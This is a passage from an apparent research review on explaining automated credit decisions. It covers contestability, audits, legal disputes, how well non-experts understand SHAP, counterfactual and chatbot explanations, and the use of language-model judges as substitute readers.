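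A justification may be easier to contest than a SHAP chart. If a lender had to write that it refuses applicants who cannot afford the repayments, and that repayments of 650 euros would leave this applicant too little income, the applicant could dispute the figure, the calculation or the rule.

But a justification can also fail to reflect how the model reached its decision, if the lender would cite the applicant's debt even when the model had relied on a postcode. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write such justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Without a check on the model, this could become the kind of generator Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, whose text sounds right because it resembles what a person would write.

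A separate justification for a decision can keep the system behind it from being examined. In the US case *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected to the use of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, in his sentencing. Stewart notes that Loomis could not verify his score or compare it with other people's. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the use of the tool. According to Górski, the courts accepted the secrecy where there was a separate rationale for the decision. The judge's reasons may have been good, but they did not help Loomis find out whether his score was correct.

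Górski accepts technical explanations but wants to stop companies from passing them to consumers unchanged. A lender should therefore have to justify a refusal in terms the applicant can dispute, and someone with access to the model should check that the stated reasons match how the model behaves.

### What legal experts made of technical explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on law and AI whether technical explanations would help a refused applicant. They trained a model on German credit data and produced explanations for a customer whose loan application it had refused. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal consultant, and the researchers also held six interviews.

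Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The first was a SHAP chart for that customer. The second, from a method called DICE, listed similar applicants whom the model would have approved. The third, from a method called LORE, gave one rule that explained the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They considered the general SHAP chart unsuitable for contesting the decision and split evenly on the individual one. DICE was the only one of the four explanations that a majority considered suitable for this purpose, and that majority was small. The experts did not find even DICE satisfactory for verifying that the decision was lawful and fair. One expert liked that it showed customers how to improve their creditworthiness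 but found it hard to imagine customers using it to assess discrimination. This fits Huang and Grote's point that recourse and contestability require different information.

Another expert thought DICE would help a customer check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But all three explanations of the individual decision came with the customer's record, so this benefit may come partly from the record.

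The experts saw two versions of the case, one in which the model correctly rated the customer a high risk and one in which that rating was wrong. Their answers hardly differed, which suggests that they judged the explanations as documents and did not discover the error from them. But the researchers did not ask them to find it. Only six people judged DICE and four judged LORE, so the study is much more useful for the objections it collected than for ranking the methods.

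### A survey of 168 legal disputes

Stewart used legal records instead of opinions as evidence, surveying 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. The disputes include court cases and regulators' actions in areas such as employment, credit, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. Stewart recorded how much evidence the people challenging each system had obtained, and whether they succeeded. Success meant a judgment in their favour, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

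Full access meant having the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant having outputs, or being able to infer a pattern from overall figures, but lacking the inputs or the logic.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still in progress | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
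| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Among resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. The one successful case without access challenged a Californian benefits agency's fraud checks, which had locked many people out. The agency abandoned the system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, so evidence played little part.

Claimants with full access to an algorithm appear to do worse than those with partial access because of six cases against online platforms. The claimants in those cases had examined the platforms' algorithms in detail, but they lost because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what users post. Without a valid legal claim, their evidence about the algorithms didn't help them.

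Stewart also recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision. Among resolved cases with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. Four cases had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed. A better explanation made no visible difference in these figures, but four cases are too few to show that explanations without access to evidence never help.

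These numbers do not show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers tend to reject cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the records. Claimants who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, so the strength of the case could explain both the access and the success. Stewart acknowledges all of this and uses the survey only to show where challenges fail.

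The unresolved cases also make the contrast less certain. If all 17 without access eventually succeeded and all 31 with access failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72%. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the contrast depends on the cases that have ended.

Another weakness is that Stewart coded all the cases alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but not that another person would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Claimants who won probably made such a claim, so this rule could have exaggerated the link between access and success. The number of failures among the cases with access also varies between seven and nine in different parts of the paper.

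A refused loan applicant also differs from most successful claimants. In all 85 resolved cases brought by a government agency or well-resourced public interest organisation, the challenger had obtained evidence. For example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after examining many applicants' results and finding that the company's software filtered out older people. A single rejected applicant would have had only their own result to examine.

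### Whether people look at the evidence

People may not use evidence even when they have it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources an AI system provided. They tested whether easier access to the evidence would make people check it more often, and how explanations affected this.

The study's 208 participants each looked at eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as its construction used. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong, and half came with low certainty. Participants could open two documents on the same screen and then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

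The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first saw an explanation of the verdict, the second saw an explanation, produced with CLUE, of why the system was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. The explanations supported the system's verdict even when it was wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
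|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

In this experiment, explanations clearly reduced how much evidence people opened but did not significantly change how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making people noticeably easier to mislead. Some participants used the explanations to find faults, and one wrote that they "could spot errors in the AI's logic".

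The result is less reassuring for a loan applicant. Participants could check the explanation against the documents with a click, and all but three opened at least one. An applicant has to write to the lender for the record and wait for it, so a convincing letter may be enough to stop them asking. However, an applicant knows their own repayments and could recognise a wrong figure at once, while the participants were unfamiliar with the claims they checked.

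The task design may also have affected how people used the evidence. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants to decide whether each claim was true, and participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked them to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. They also left out the names of the documents' sources. Participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some took statistics as a good sign. People might trust a lender's letter full of figures for the same reason, even if the figures are wrong.

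Participants who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). If applicants behave similarly, a lender that raises trust with friendlier letters could end up with fewer applicants checking their records.

### What an outside auditor can check

An applicant cannot detect some faults from her own case alone. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 0.02 from every woman's score, and 5,000 women apply in a year. If 3% of them would have scored at least 0.60 but less than 0.62 without the penalty, the lender wrongly refuses 150 women. Each receives a letter that truthfully lists debt as the largest influence on her score. An auditor who can rerun all 5,000 applications with the sex changed will quickly find the 150 cases.

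The table lists this and other checks that require more than one person's file.

| What the auditor checks | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do the reasons in the letters match what drove the scores? | All refusal letters, the data behind them, and the model |
| Does the model treat one group worse than another? | Applications and results, with each person's group |
| Do scores match repayments? | Past scores and repayment records |
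| Would equally good models have decided differently? | The training data, and permission to train other models |
| Does the lender correct errors that applicants prove? | Appeal files, and the version of the model that made each decision |

Auditors can find it difficult to get the access they need. For example, a lender that doesn't record applicants' ethnicity can't provide it. The auditor then has to collect it from the applicants or estimate it, and an estimate could hide a disparity.

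Regulators have the strongest legal position. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and other information it needs. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which weakens the argument that an audit would expose trade secrets. The AI Act also lets market surveillance authorities examine source code in some circumstances. Independent researchers usually need the lender's consent, and an auditor chosen and paid by the lender may hesitate to report that most of the lender's letters are wrong.

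*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes giving US government agencies a reason to accept audits. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which they classify as high-impact. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A court reviewing a decision would defer to the agency if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo expects this to save effort, because one audit can support many decisions.

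That saving is also the proposal's main risk for individuals, because a court that deferred to the audit might not look closely at the cases the system got wrong. Audits also go out of date when developers change the model. Caputo suggests requiring a new procedure when a change amounts to amending the rule the system applies. A smaller update could still reverse the decision for someone close to a threshold.

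Stewart makes a related complaint about existing audit laws. An applicant who learns that a system disadvantages a group by 3% overall cannot use that figure to show that their own refusal was wrong. In the invented example, however, the auditor knows which 150 women the penalty affected. A law could require the lender to write to them and reconsider their applications, so that they would not have to discover the fault and appeal individually.

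### What few appeals mean

People who are refused a loan may fail to appeal because they believe a convincing letter, do not know how to appeal, or expect to lose. A low number of appeals therefore does not prove that a lender's decisions are fair or its letters clear. The next table compares two invented lenders that each refuse 1,000 people.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 200 |
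| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 16 | 16 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 4 | 4 |
| Total appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals that succeed | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 4 | 184 |

The two lenders look identical in the appeal records, even though lender B makes ten times as many mistakes, because only 8% of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, compared with 80% at lender A. The success rate of appeals doesn't show this difference either, because it covers only people who appealed.

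A change in the number of appeals over time is just as ambiguous. If appeals fall by half after the lender rewrites its letters, the new letters may have shown people that their refusals were correct, or they may have persuaded people with good cases to give up. A lender that judged its letters by how few appeals they led to would have no reason to prefer the first result.

An auditor can tell the two lenders apart by reviewing refusals that nobody contested, of which each lender has 980. A random sample of 100 from each would typically contain about 19 wrong refusals at lender B and none or one at lender A. The auditor should also ask people in the sample why they did not appeal. Such a review works well for wrong data and miscalculations, which have a correct answer, but less well for borderline scores.

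### Planting errors in the records

The auditor may miss errors too. One way to estimate how many is to plant some. The auditor copies 1,000 old files, so that no applicant suffers, and someone else changes the figures in 50 of the copies. If the reviewers find 30 of the 50 planted errors, they have a detection rate of 60%. Suppose they also find 12 real errors. The estimated total is then

real errors found / detection rate = 12 / 0.60 = 20,

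so about eight real errors remain undiscovered. The same method can test a lender's appeals department, if the auditor submits planted cases together with proof of the error and counts how many the department corrects.

The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers find only 30% of the real errors, the true total is 40, not 20. Planted errors are probably easier to find, because someone had to think of them first. A wrong repayment figure is easy to plant, but a flaw that affects applicants with an unusual combination of circumstances may not occur to anyone.

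Tests with volunteers playing the applicants have further limits. Half the verdicts in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If only 2% of refusals were wrong, people might stop checking for errors. An auditor can plant errors at a realistic rate, but would then need many more volunteers to collect enough wrong refusals.

Volunteers also don't need the loan, have set aside time for the task and know that someone wants them to look for mistakes. A real applicant may be ashamed of the refusal, busy, or afraid of annoying a lender they will need again. Tests with planted errors can therefore show whether people are able to find and prove a fault, but only a review of uncontested refusals can show how many people with a good case never challenge the decision.

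## Whether non-experts understand an explanation correctly

A loan applicant who mistakenly thinks they understand a refusal letter may not challenge a wrong decision. The lender may also assume the applicant understands the letter if people in a survey called it clear. But understanding a letter can mean four different things, and a reader can do well on one and badly on another.

| What "understanding" means | How to measure it | Question about the refusal letter |
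|---|---|---|
| The text is easy to read | Readability formula | How long are the words and sentences? |
| The reader feels that they understand | Rating scale | "From 1 to 7, how well do you understand why we refused your loan?" |
| The reader can recall what the text says | Quiz, or explaining the letter back | "What reason did we give?" |
| The reader draws only the conclusions the text supports | Prediction or inference task | "Would we have approved the loan if you had earned 200 euros a month more?" |

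The last question can't be answered using the letter alone. The lender wrote that repayments 200 euros lower would have led to approval, but it gave no figure for income. An applicant who answers "yes" may remember the whole letter and still take on extra work for a raise that doesn't change the score.

### What each instrument measures

A readability formula works without any readers. One of the best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which dates from 1948:

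206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

Higher scores mean easier text, and most prose falls between 0 and 100. The sentence "We refused your loan because your debt is high relative to your income" has 13 words and 18 syllables, so it scores about 76, which is fairly easy. Swapping "debt" and "income" would make the reason absurd but leave the score unchanged. A lender can use the formula to catch long sentences, but not to detect false ones or to show that anyone understood the letter.

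A rating scale records how well readers feel they understand an explanation, but they may not all be rating the same kind of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a loan applicant who rates a decision letter 6 out of 7 may mean that they know what to do next, while the lender thinks they know how the decision was reached.

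A quiz shows whether the reader took in the content. Explaining the lender's letter back is a harder test than multiple choice, because the reader has to produce the answer instead of recognising it. But someone can repeat "high debt relative to income" without knowing that the lender divided their debt by their income.

An inference task comes closest to what applicants do with a letter, which is to decide what to change or whether to complain. It is also the hardest to write, because the evaluator needs an answer key. For example, repayments 300 euros lower would probably also have led to approval, and most people would say so, but the letter doesn't guarantee it. Some models give a worse result when an application improves, like the German credit model that gave a better result for a slightly larger loan. An evaluator should drop questions that the letter doesn't settle, or accept both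 answers.

### When confidence exceeds knowledge

People tend to think they understand how things work more deeply than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

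In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations of a loan model. They suspected that people who can name the parts of a system believe they know how the parts work together. For example, an applicant who learns that debt and time in a job both count still doesn't know how the model combines them.

Participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail of a request had raised or lowered that estimate. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 crowdworkers did the study alone. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

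| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised participants | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates alone | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowdworkers feel better informed, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. On six of the test's eight questions, participants placed an applicant's risk in one of five ranges, and on the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would give about 1.87 right answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised participants averaged 2.85 and the crowdworkers 2.66, so they had learned something, but much less than their ratings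 suggested.

Everyone in the study saw the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved the predictions. The test was also hard, because SHAP explains one estimate at a time and participants had to work out the model's general behaviour. Doing badly on it might lower anyone's opinion of their own understanding, whatever they had read. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. A drop in confidence after explaining a letter back may therefore reflect general modesty as well as a gap the reader has found in their understanding of the letter.

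Language models can now write a plain-language text for almost any chart, so it matters more whether readers understand or only feel that they do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts, including one about credit risk. Each of 128 participants saw the charts both with and without the text. With the text, their average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

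Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone's understanding was accurate, and that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of better understanding just as well as a real improvement. Almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding. If that gain in understanding was partly an illusion, some of the added trust has no good basis.

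Some of the text also gave readers a reason for trust unrelated to understanding. In the example about faulty circuit boards, GPT-5.6 Sol's text cited an earlier study in which such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Of the seven examples, this one produced the largest gain in how well participants felt they understood. Participants also did not spend significantly longer on the pages that contained the six-part text.

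A refused applicant who asks a chatbot about the letter may be in a similar position. In the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. Earlier experiments found the same effect for searching the internet.

Explanations can also improve actual comprehension. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested 60 people without AI expertise before and after they either read more about an explanation or discussed it with one of two chatbots. Those who talked to the chatbot that the researchers had trained for this purpose improved most, both on comprehension tests and in their ratings. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 83 people videos of what they believed was a self-driving car. Participants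 who received a written explanation and answers to their own questions understood the car's decisions better than those who received no explanation or only the answers. The researchers don't report that this combination beat the written explanation alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the written explanation.

### Answers the explanation does not contain

The questions in most comprehension tests are about things the explanation covers. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reports what happens when readers want to know something the explanation does not cover. The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about an invented applicant, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31 from a model with six inputs.

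Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. The first was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual explanation. The third was a set of curves, one for each input, that showed how Alex's score would change if only that input changed. (Researchers call these individual conditional expectation, or ICE, curves.) For each explanation, participants answered four questions:

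1. Which three inputs affected the score most?
2. Did a certain input raise or lower the score?
3. Would a higher value of that input raise or lower the score?
4. What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

None of the explanations answers all four questions. The SHAP chart answers the first two, the curves answer the last two, and the counterfactual answers only the fourth. Participants mostly understood what each explanation showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption.

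Four people treated the SHAP chart as advice on what to change. One reasoned that three inputs had lowered the score, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". But an input can also lower the score because its value is too high. Suppose a model gives its best scores to people with two credit cards. A SHAP chart could show −0.04 both for an applicant with no cards and for one with six, although the first should open an account and the second should close some.

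Seven of the nine thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. A reader of the refusal letter could infer the same from the sentence about 200 euros. Debt was the main cause here, but the sentence doesn't establish that. The applicant missed the threshold by 0.02, and more time in the job might also have made up the difference. If so, the lender could have written an equally true sentence about the job, and the same reader would have concluded that the job mattered most.

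All nine participants misread the curves at least once. They all judged an input's importance by the slope or shape of its curve and assumed that what held for Alex would hold for other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software design. An explanation leaves out how it was produced, which does no harm until a reader has a question that only those details could answer. The same explanation can therefore serve one reader well and mislead another with a different question.

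### Why more explanations did not help

In the second part of the interviews, Xuan and colleagues gave participants all three explanations together. This did not resolve the misunderstandings, which suggests that a lack of information was not their only cause. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. They treated the others as confirmation when these seemed to agree, and ignored them when they did not. One person had wrongly used the curves to rank the inputs, found a similar ranking in the SHAP chart, and took this as proof that the curves could show importance.

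Next, participants talked to a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to find, but many did not correct their original mistake. One read a correct explanation of which inputs had mattered and still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had not pointed out why the earlier reasoning was wrong.

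Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that compares the user's question with a list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and presents a second one that can. For example, if a user asked which curve matters most, the chatbot would explain that each curve shows the effect of changing one input, not how much that input contributed to the current score, and then show a SHAP chart.

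The researchers tested this design online with 316 people. About half worked with SHAP charts and half with curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full system. Everyone practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

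| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answer present | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, answer missing | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, answer missing | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without help, people who saw the curves recognised that an answer was missing about one time in six. Random guessing among "positively", "negatively" and "cannot tell" would be right one time in three, so these readers were using a wrong method rather than guessing.

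Stating the limits helped, and adding the second explanation helped further. Xuan and colleagues suggest that readers who learn only that an explanation lacks the answer to their question still want that answer, and that seeing where it appears makes the difference between the two explanations easier to remember. This fits teaching research they cite, in which people gave up a misconception more readily when a text both rejected it and supplied an alternative.

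The groups with a chatbot had learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They also did better on the answerable SHAP questions, and the full system raised scores on the answerable questions about curves by 13.4 percentage points. Learning only that "cannot tell" is often right would not explain these gains, because someone who gave that response every time would get all six unanswerable questions right and all four answerable ones wrong.

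Other features of the experiment make the result less certain. The people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, so some of the gain may come from practice. No online group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the finding that extra explanations alone do not correct mistakes comes from only nine interviews. The overall scores reported for two of the SHAP groups are also four to five points higher than the figures in the table imply, though this discrepancy does not affect the size or direction of the improvement. Even the best group invented an answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

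The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand. People who learned only about the limits of the SHAP chart understood it better than people who saw the chart alone, but rated it as less detailed. A lender that chose its letters by satisfaction scores might therefore remove a sentence about limits that was preventing mistakes.

The lender could add a note to the refusal letter: "This is one change that would have been enough for approval, but it doesn't show which factor counted most." A short list of the main factors could follow. This study suggests that the applicant needs both.

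### Experts misread explanations too

Training doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. They studied two tools, the SHAP software and a package for building models in which each input has a separate effect that a user can plot. According to *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), the data scientists trusted the tools too much, misused them, and generally could not explain what the charts showed. Chromik and colleagues add that the data scientists took the charts at face value and did not use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model.

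These participants were looking for faults in a model, while Alex's readers were looking for the reasons behind one person's score. Because the tasks differed, the two studies can't show whether experts misread explanations more or less often than lay readers. They do make it unlikely that lay readers go wrong only because they lack technical training. A data scientist who has learned how SHAP works may still look at a chart and forget which conclusions it supports.

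### Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

Self-explanations contain no charts, so they might be easier to use correctly. In January 2026 Hong and Roth tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then after seeing it.

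Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The abstract states that self-explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people and AI judges, but the human results are much weaker. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain amounts to about 14 more right answers. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers made the related questions. It rose from 76% to 82% for questions made by adding background facts to the original, did not change for those written by the model Llama-3.3, and fell from 56% to 54% for those written by GPT-3.5.

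The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a rule that also applies to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict its answer about how many pupils are sure of getting lunch. Other explanations contained a memorable detail that did not determine the next answer. One volunteer noticed that GPT-4 had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Such explanations, which Hong and Roth describe as persuasive but not diagnostic, sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

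A loan applicant makes the same kind of prediction when planning a new application. If the explanation raises their confidence much more than their accuracy, they may use their savings to pay off a debt when they would otherwise have asked the lender first.

### AI judges as substitute readers

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of human readers. Hong and Roth tested explanations from three models on two language-model judges, one weaker and one stronger. The explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with two for people.

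Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, while the judges first decided whether they could infer the answer, and Hong and Roth report a separate "guess rate" for them. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, worse than chance, probably because not guessing counted as a miss. If so, explanations could have raised the judge's score partly by making it guess more often. The judges also read explanations by all three models, while the volunteers read only GPT-4's.

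The more direct comparison is whether a judge and a person make the same prediction about the same question. They did so 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. That is close to what unrelated readers would achieve. Suppose a person is right 61% of the time and a judge 80%, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is

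0.61 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.57,

or 57% of the time. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how little an agreement of 60% reveals about whether a judge reads as people do.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for a human reader in testing whether people understand an explanation. It has usually been trained on a lot of text about SHAP and counterfactuals, and it doesn't skim a letter or get distracted by money worries, as a person might. Mayne and colleagues used only AI predictors to test self-explanations. Their results are good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but they don't show that a chatbot user could extract it.

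Model judges can still save work. A lender with twenty draft letters could use a judge to discard any in which even a capable model cannot find the reason, then test the rest on people. Before relying on judges for more than this, the lender should compare their answers with lay readers' answers to each question. Similar average scores are not enough, because a judge and a group of people could both score 70% while failing different questions.

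### Relying on experts instead

One might conclude from such results that explaining AI decisions to the public is a mistake. Huang and Grote report that Grote and Paulo argued this in 2025, on the grounds that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an explanation of an algorithm correctly, and institutions can't assume lay people have either. Most people can't check a clinical trial either. They rely on arrangements that ensure competent experts produce sound results, and they could rely on similar arrangements for AI.

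This is a strong argument about the model as a whole. A loan applicant cannot measure calibration, retrain a hundred models or test whether the letters explaining decisions match their actual causes, and clearer writing would not change that. An expert who has done this work can give the applicant a better reason for trusting the model than a SHAP chart can.

The first of Huang and Grote's two replies is that counterfactual explanations demand less than other kinds, because people learn early to think about how things could have gone differently. Psychologists say this ability begins some time between the ages of five and twelve. But people who can follow a counterfactual may still draw invalid conclusions from it. Seven of the nine participants in Xuan and colleagues' study understood which changes would have raised Alex's score, but then wrongly inferred which inputs had mattered most.

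The second reply, which relies on their distinction between justification and contestability, is more convincing. Expert approval of the model would not reveal that the lender had counted a repayment that ended last year. The applicant can recognise that error without knowing statistics, if the lender shows them the figure.

The experiments also suggest that lay readers' difficulties can be partly overcome. People who saw only a SHAP chart answered two-thirds of the answerable questions correctly, and a few minutes with a chatbot more than doubled their success on the unanswerable ones. Because such a short session helped so much, a lack of statistical education is probably not the only cause of their difficulties.

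Expert assurance also has comprehension problems. The people providing it would be much like the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, and applicants would have to interpret it correctly. If a lender printed "independent experts have checked our model" on the letter, some readers might conclude that an expert had checked their application. A lender should test that sentence like any other, by asking readers whether anyone has reviewed their own case and offering "cannot tell" as an answer.

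The applicant therefore needs both experts who can vouch for the model and a letter that contains what only the applicant can check, in a form that people like the applicant have shown they can use.

### Why comprehension is hard to measure

The people in these studies differ from refused loan applicants. Crowdworkers are paid for finishing, and nothing happens to them if they misunderstand. Chromik and colleagues' crowdworkers spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes for the supervised participants, and their predictions were further from the model's. In Truss and colleagues' study, only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, although the gains were similar among those 75. About 59% also reported using explanation tools at least weekly, which few loan applicants do.

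A real applicant might read more carefully because money is at stake, or take in less because they are upset. Researchers can't assume the two effects cancel out. They could ask recently refused applicants to read their own letters, but those applicants have had time to talk to friends or the lender, so the test would no longer measure the letter alone.

A test can also change what it measures. A reader who has to explain the letter back may notice that they don't know what "relative to income" means, and look again. The "cannot tell" option hints that an answer may be missing. The refusal letter has no such hint, so applicants may invent answers even more often than the participants in Xuan and colleagues' online study did. An open question such as "What would you do next, and why?" avoids the hint, but someone has to read and mark every reply. If an evaluator wants to use several tests,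 it is safer to give each one to a different group.

Simplifying an explanation can improve its scores for readability, clarity and recall while removing information that readers need. Suppose the lender shortens its reason to "Your debt is too high." The Flesch score rises from about 76 to 117, which is above the usual range, and readers would probably find the sentence clearer and remember it better. But the lender has left out income. An applicant whose salary the lender had recorded wrongly would now have no reason to check it, and one with modest debts and a low income would be puzzled or offended. A quiz based on the new letter would not detect the omission, because its questions would cover only what the letter still contains. The evaluator should first write questions based on what an applicant needs to know, then use the same questions for every draft.

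Averages can hide the readers who understand least. Suppose 100 people read each of two letters and answer ten questions.

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who do well | 100 people with 7 right answers | 75 people with 9 right answers |
| Readers who do badly | None | 25 people with 2 right answers |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.25 |

Letter B has the higher average, but a quarter of its readers understand almost nothing. If those 25 read the language less well or have less schooling than the others, choosing Letter B would consistently fail the same groups of people. The lender should report the average score, how many readers fall below a minimum score, and who those readers are.

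Even that won't help if such readers never take part. Chromik and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers with a university degree, and about nine in ten of Truss and colleagues' participants had a bachelor's or master's degree. Truss and colleagues also required fluent English, and Xuan and colleagues required a desktop computer for their online study. Each requirement has a practical reason, but together they exclude many of the people who would find a refusal letter hardest to understand. A lender that wants to know how well those people understand its letters has to recruit them deliberately, for example through advice centres or language classes, and let them take the test on paper or with someone reading the questions aloud.

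## Using the criteria together

Improving a lender's letter on one criterion can make the letter worse on another. The lender can sometimes avoid this by layering the explanation, giving a short reason first and more detail on request. In other cases, the lender has to choose between the criteria.

### Where the criteria conflict

A faithful account can be too long to follow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in language models and edit the prompts to learn what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a small program that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range as 2 to 9 when the program returns 2 to 11. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses.

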